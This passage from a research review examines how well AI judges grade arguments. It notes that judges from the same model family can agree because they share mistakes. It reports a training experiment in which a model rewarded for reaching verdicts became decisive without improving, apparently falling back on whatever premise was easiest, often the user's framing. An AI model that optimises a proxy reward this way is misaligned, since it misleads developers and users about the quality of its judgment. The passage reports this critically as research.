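*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a more general measure of expert agreement, based on an older set of arguments that three experts had rated for quality. The rank correlation between pairs of experts ranged from 0.428 to 0.545, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Leaving ties aside, two experts would have preferred the same argument in roughly 71 to 77% of comparisons. A mid-sized AI judge's correlations with the three experts were 0.47, 0.45 and 0.45, so it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another.

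That is encouraging for anyone who wants a substitute for an expert, but experts disagree about a quarter of the time, so matching them can't show that a judge is right about the hard cases. The same researchers tested AI judges on 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had rated. A small AI judge picked the crowd's favourite 93.3% of the time when the crowd strongly preferred one argument, but only 55.0% of the time when the crowd was nearly evenly split. These percentages exclude pairs on which the judge declared a tie or gave a different answer when the arguments were swapped. The crowd's beliefs probably affected its ratings too.

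Other researchers check AI judges against each other. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), models defended their verdicts on 200 dilemmas and two AI judges scored the defences. Most models almost never failed a criterion. The judges' scores agreed closely, and the researchers took this as a sign that the scores measured a real property of the defences.

AI judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found strong agreement among leading models that judged debates, but traced part of that agreement to models from the same family, which learn from similar text. Accuracy estimated from the judges' consensus didn't reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest on the criterion for whether a speaker's claims are true and supported, which matters most for spotting a convincing falsehood.

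### Rewarding good moral arguments

If a model can grade arguments, developers can train it to write better ones and hope that its moral judgment also improves. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with a small model. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, wrote them in formal logic, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties as written. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then compared them in pairs, and the arguments it preferred earned a higher reward.

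| Test on new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives an indirect reply | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. It sided with both parties to a quarrel nearly as often as before, and it chose the right moral of a fable less often. It also used "must" and "should" more, and "because" and "though" less. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is usually whatever the user has just said.

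The experiment used only one small model, trained once in each of three versions, and no human read its arguments. The model itself scored the second and fourth measures, although a larger model confirmed the direction of both changes. The results provide little evidence about what a much more capable system would learn. But they show that a developer who checked only for consistency would have counted this training as a success.
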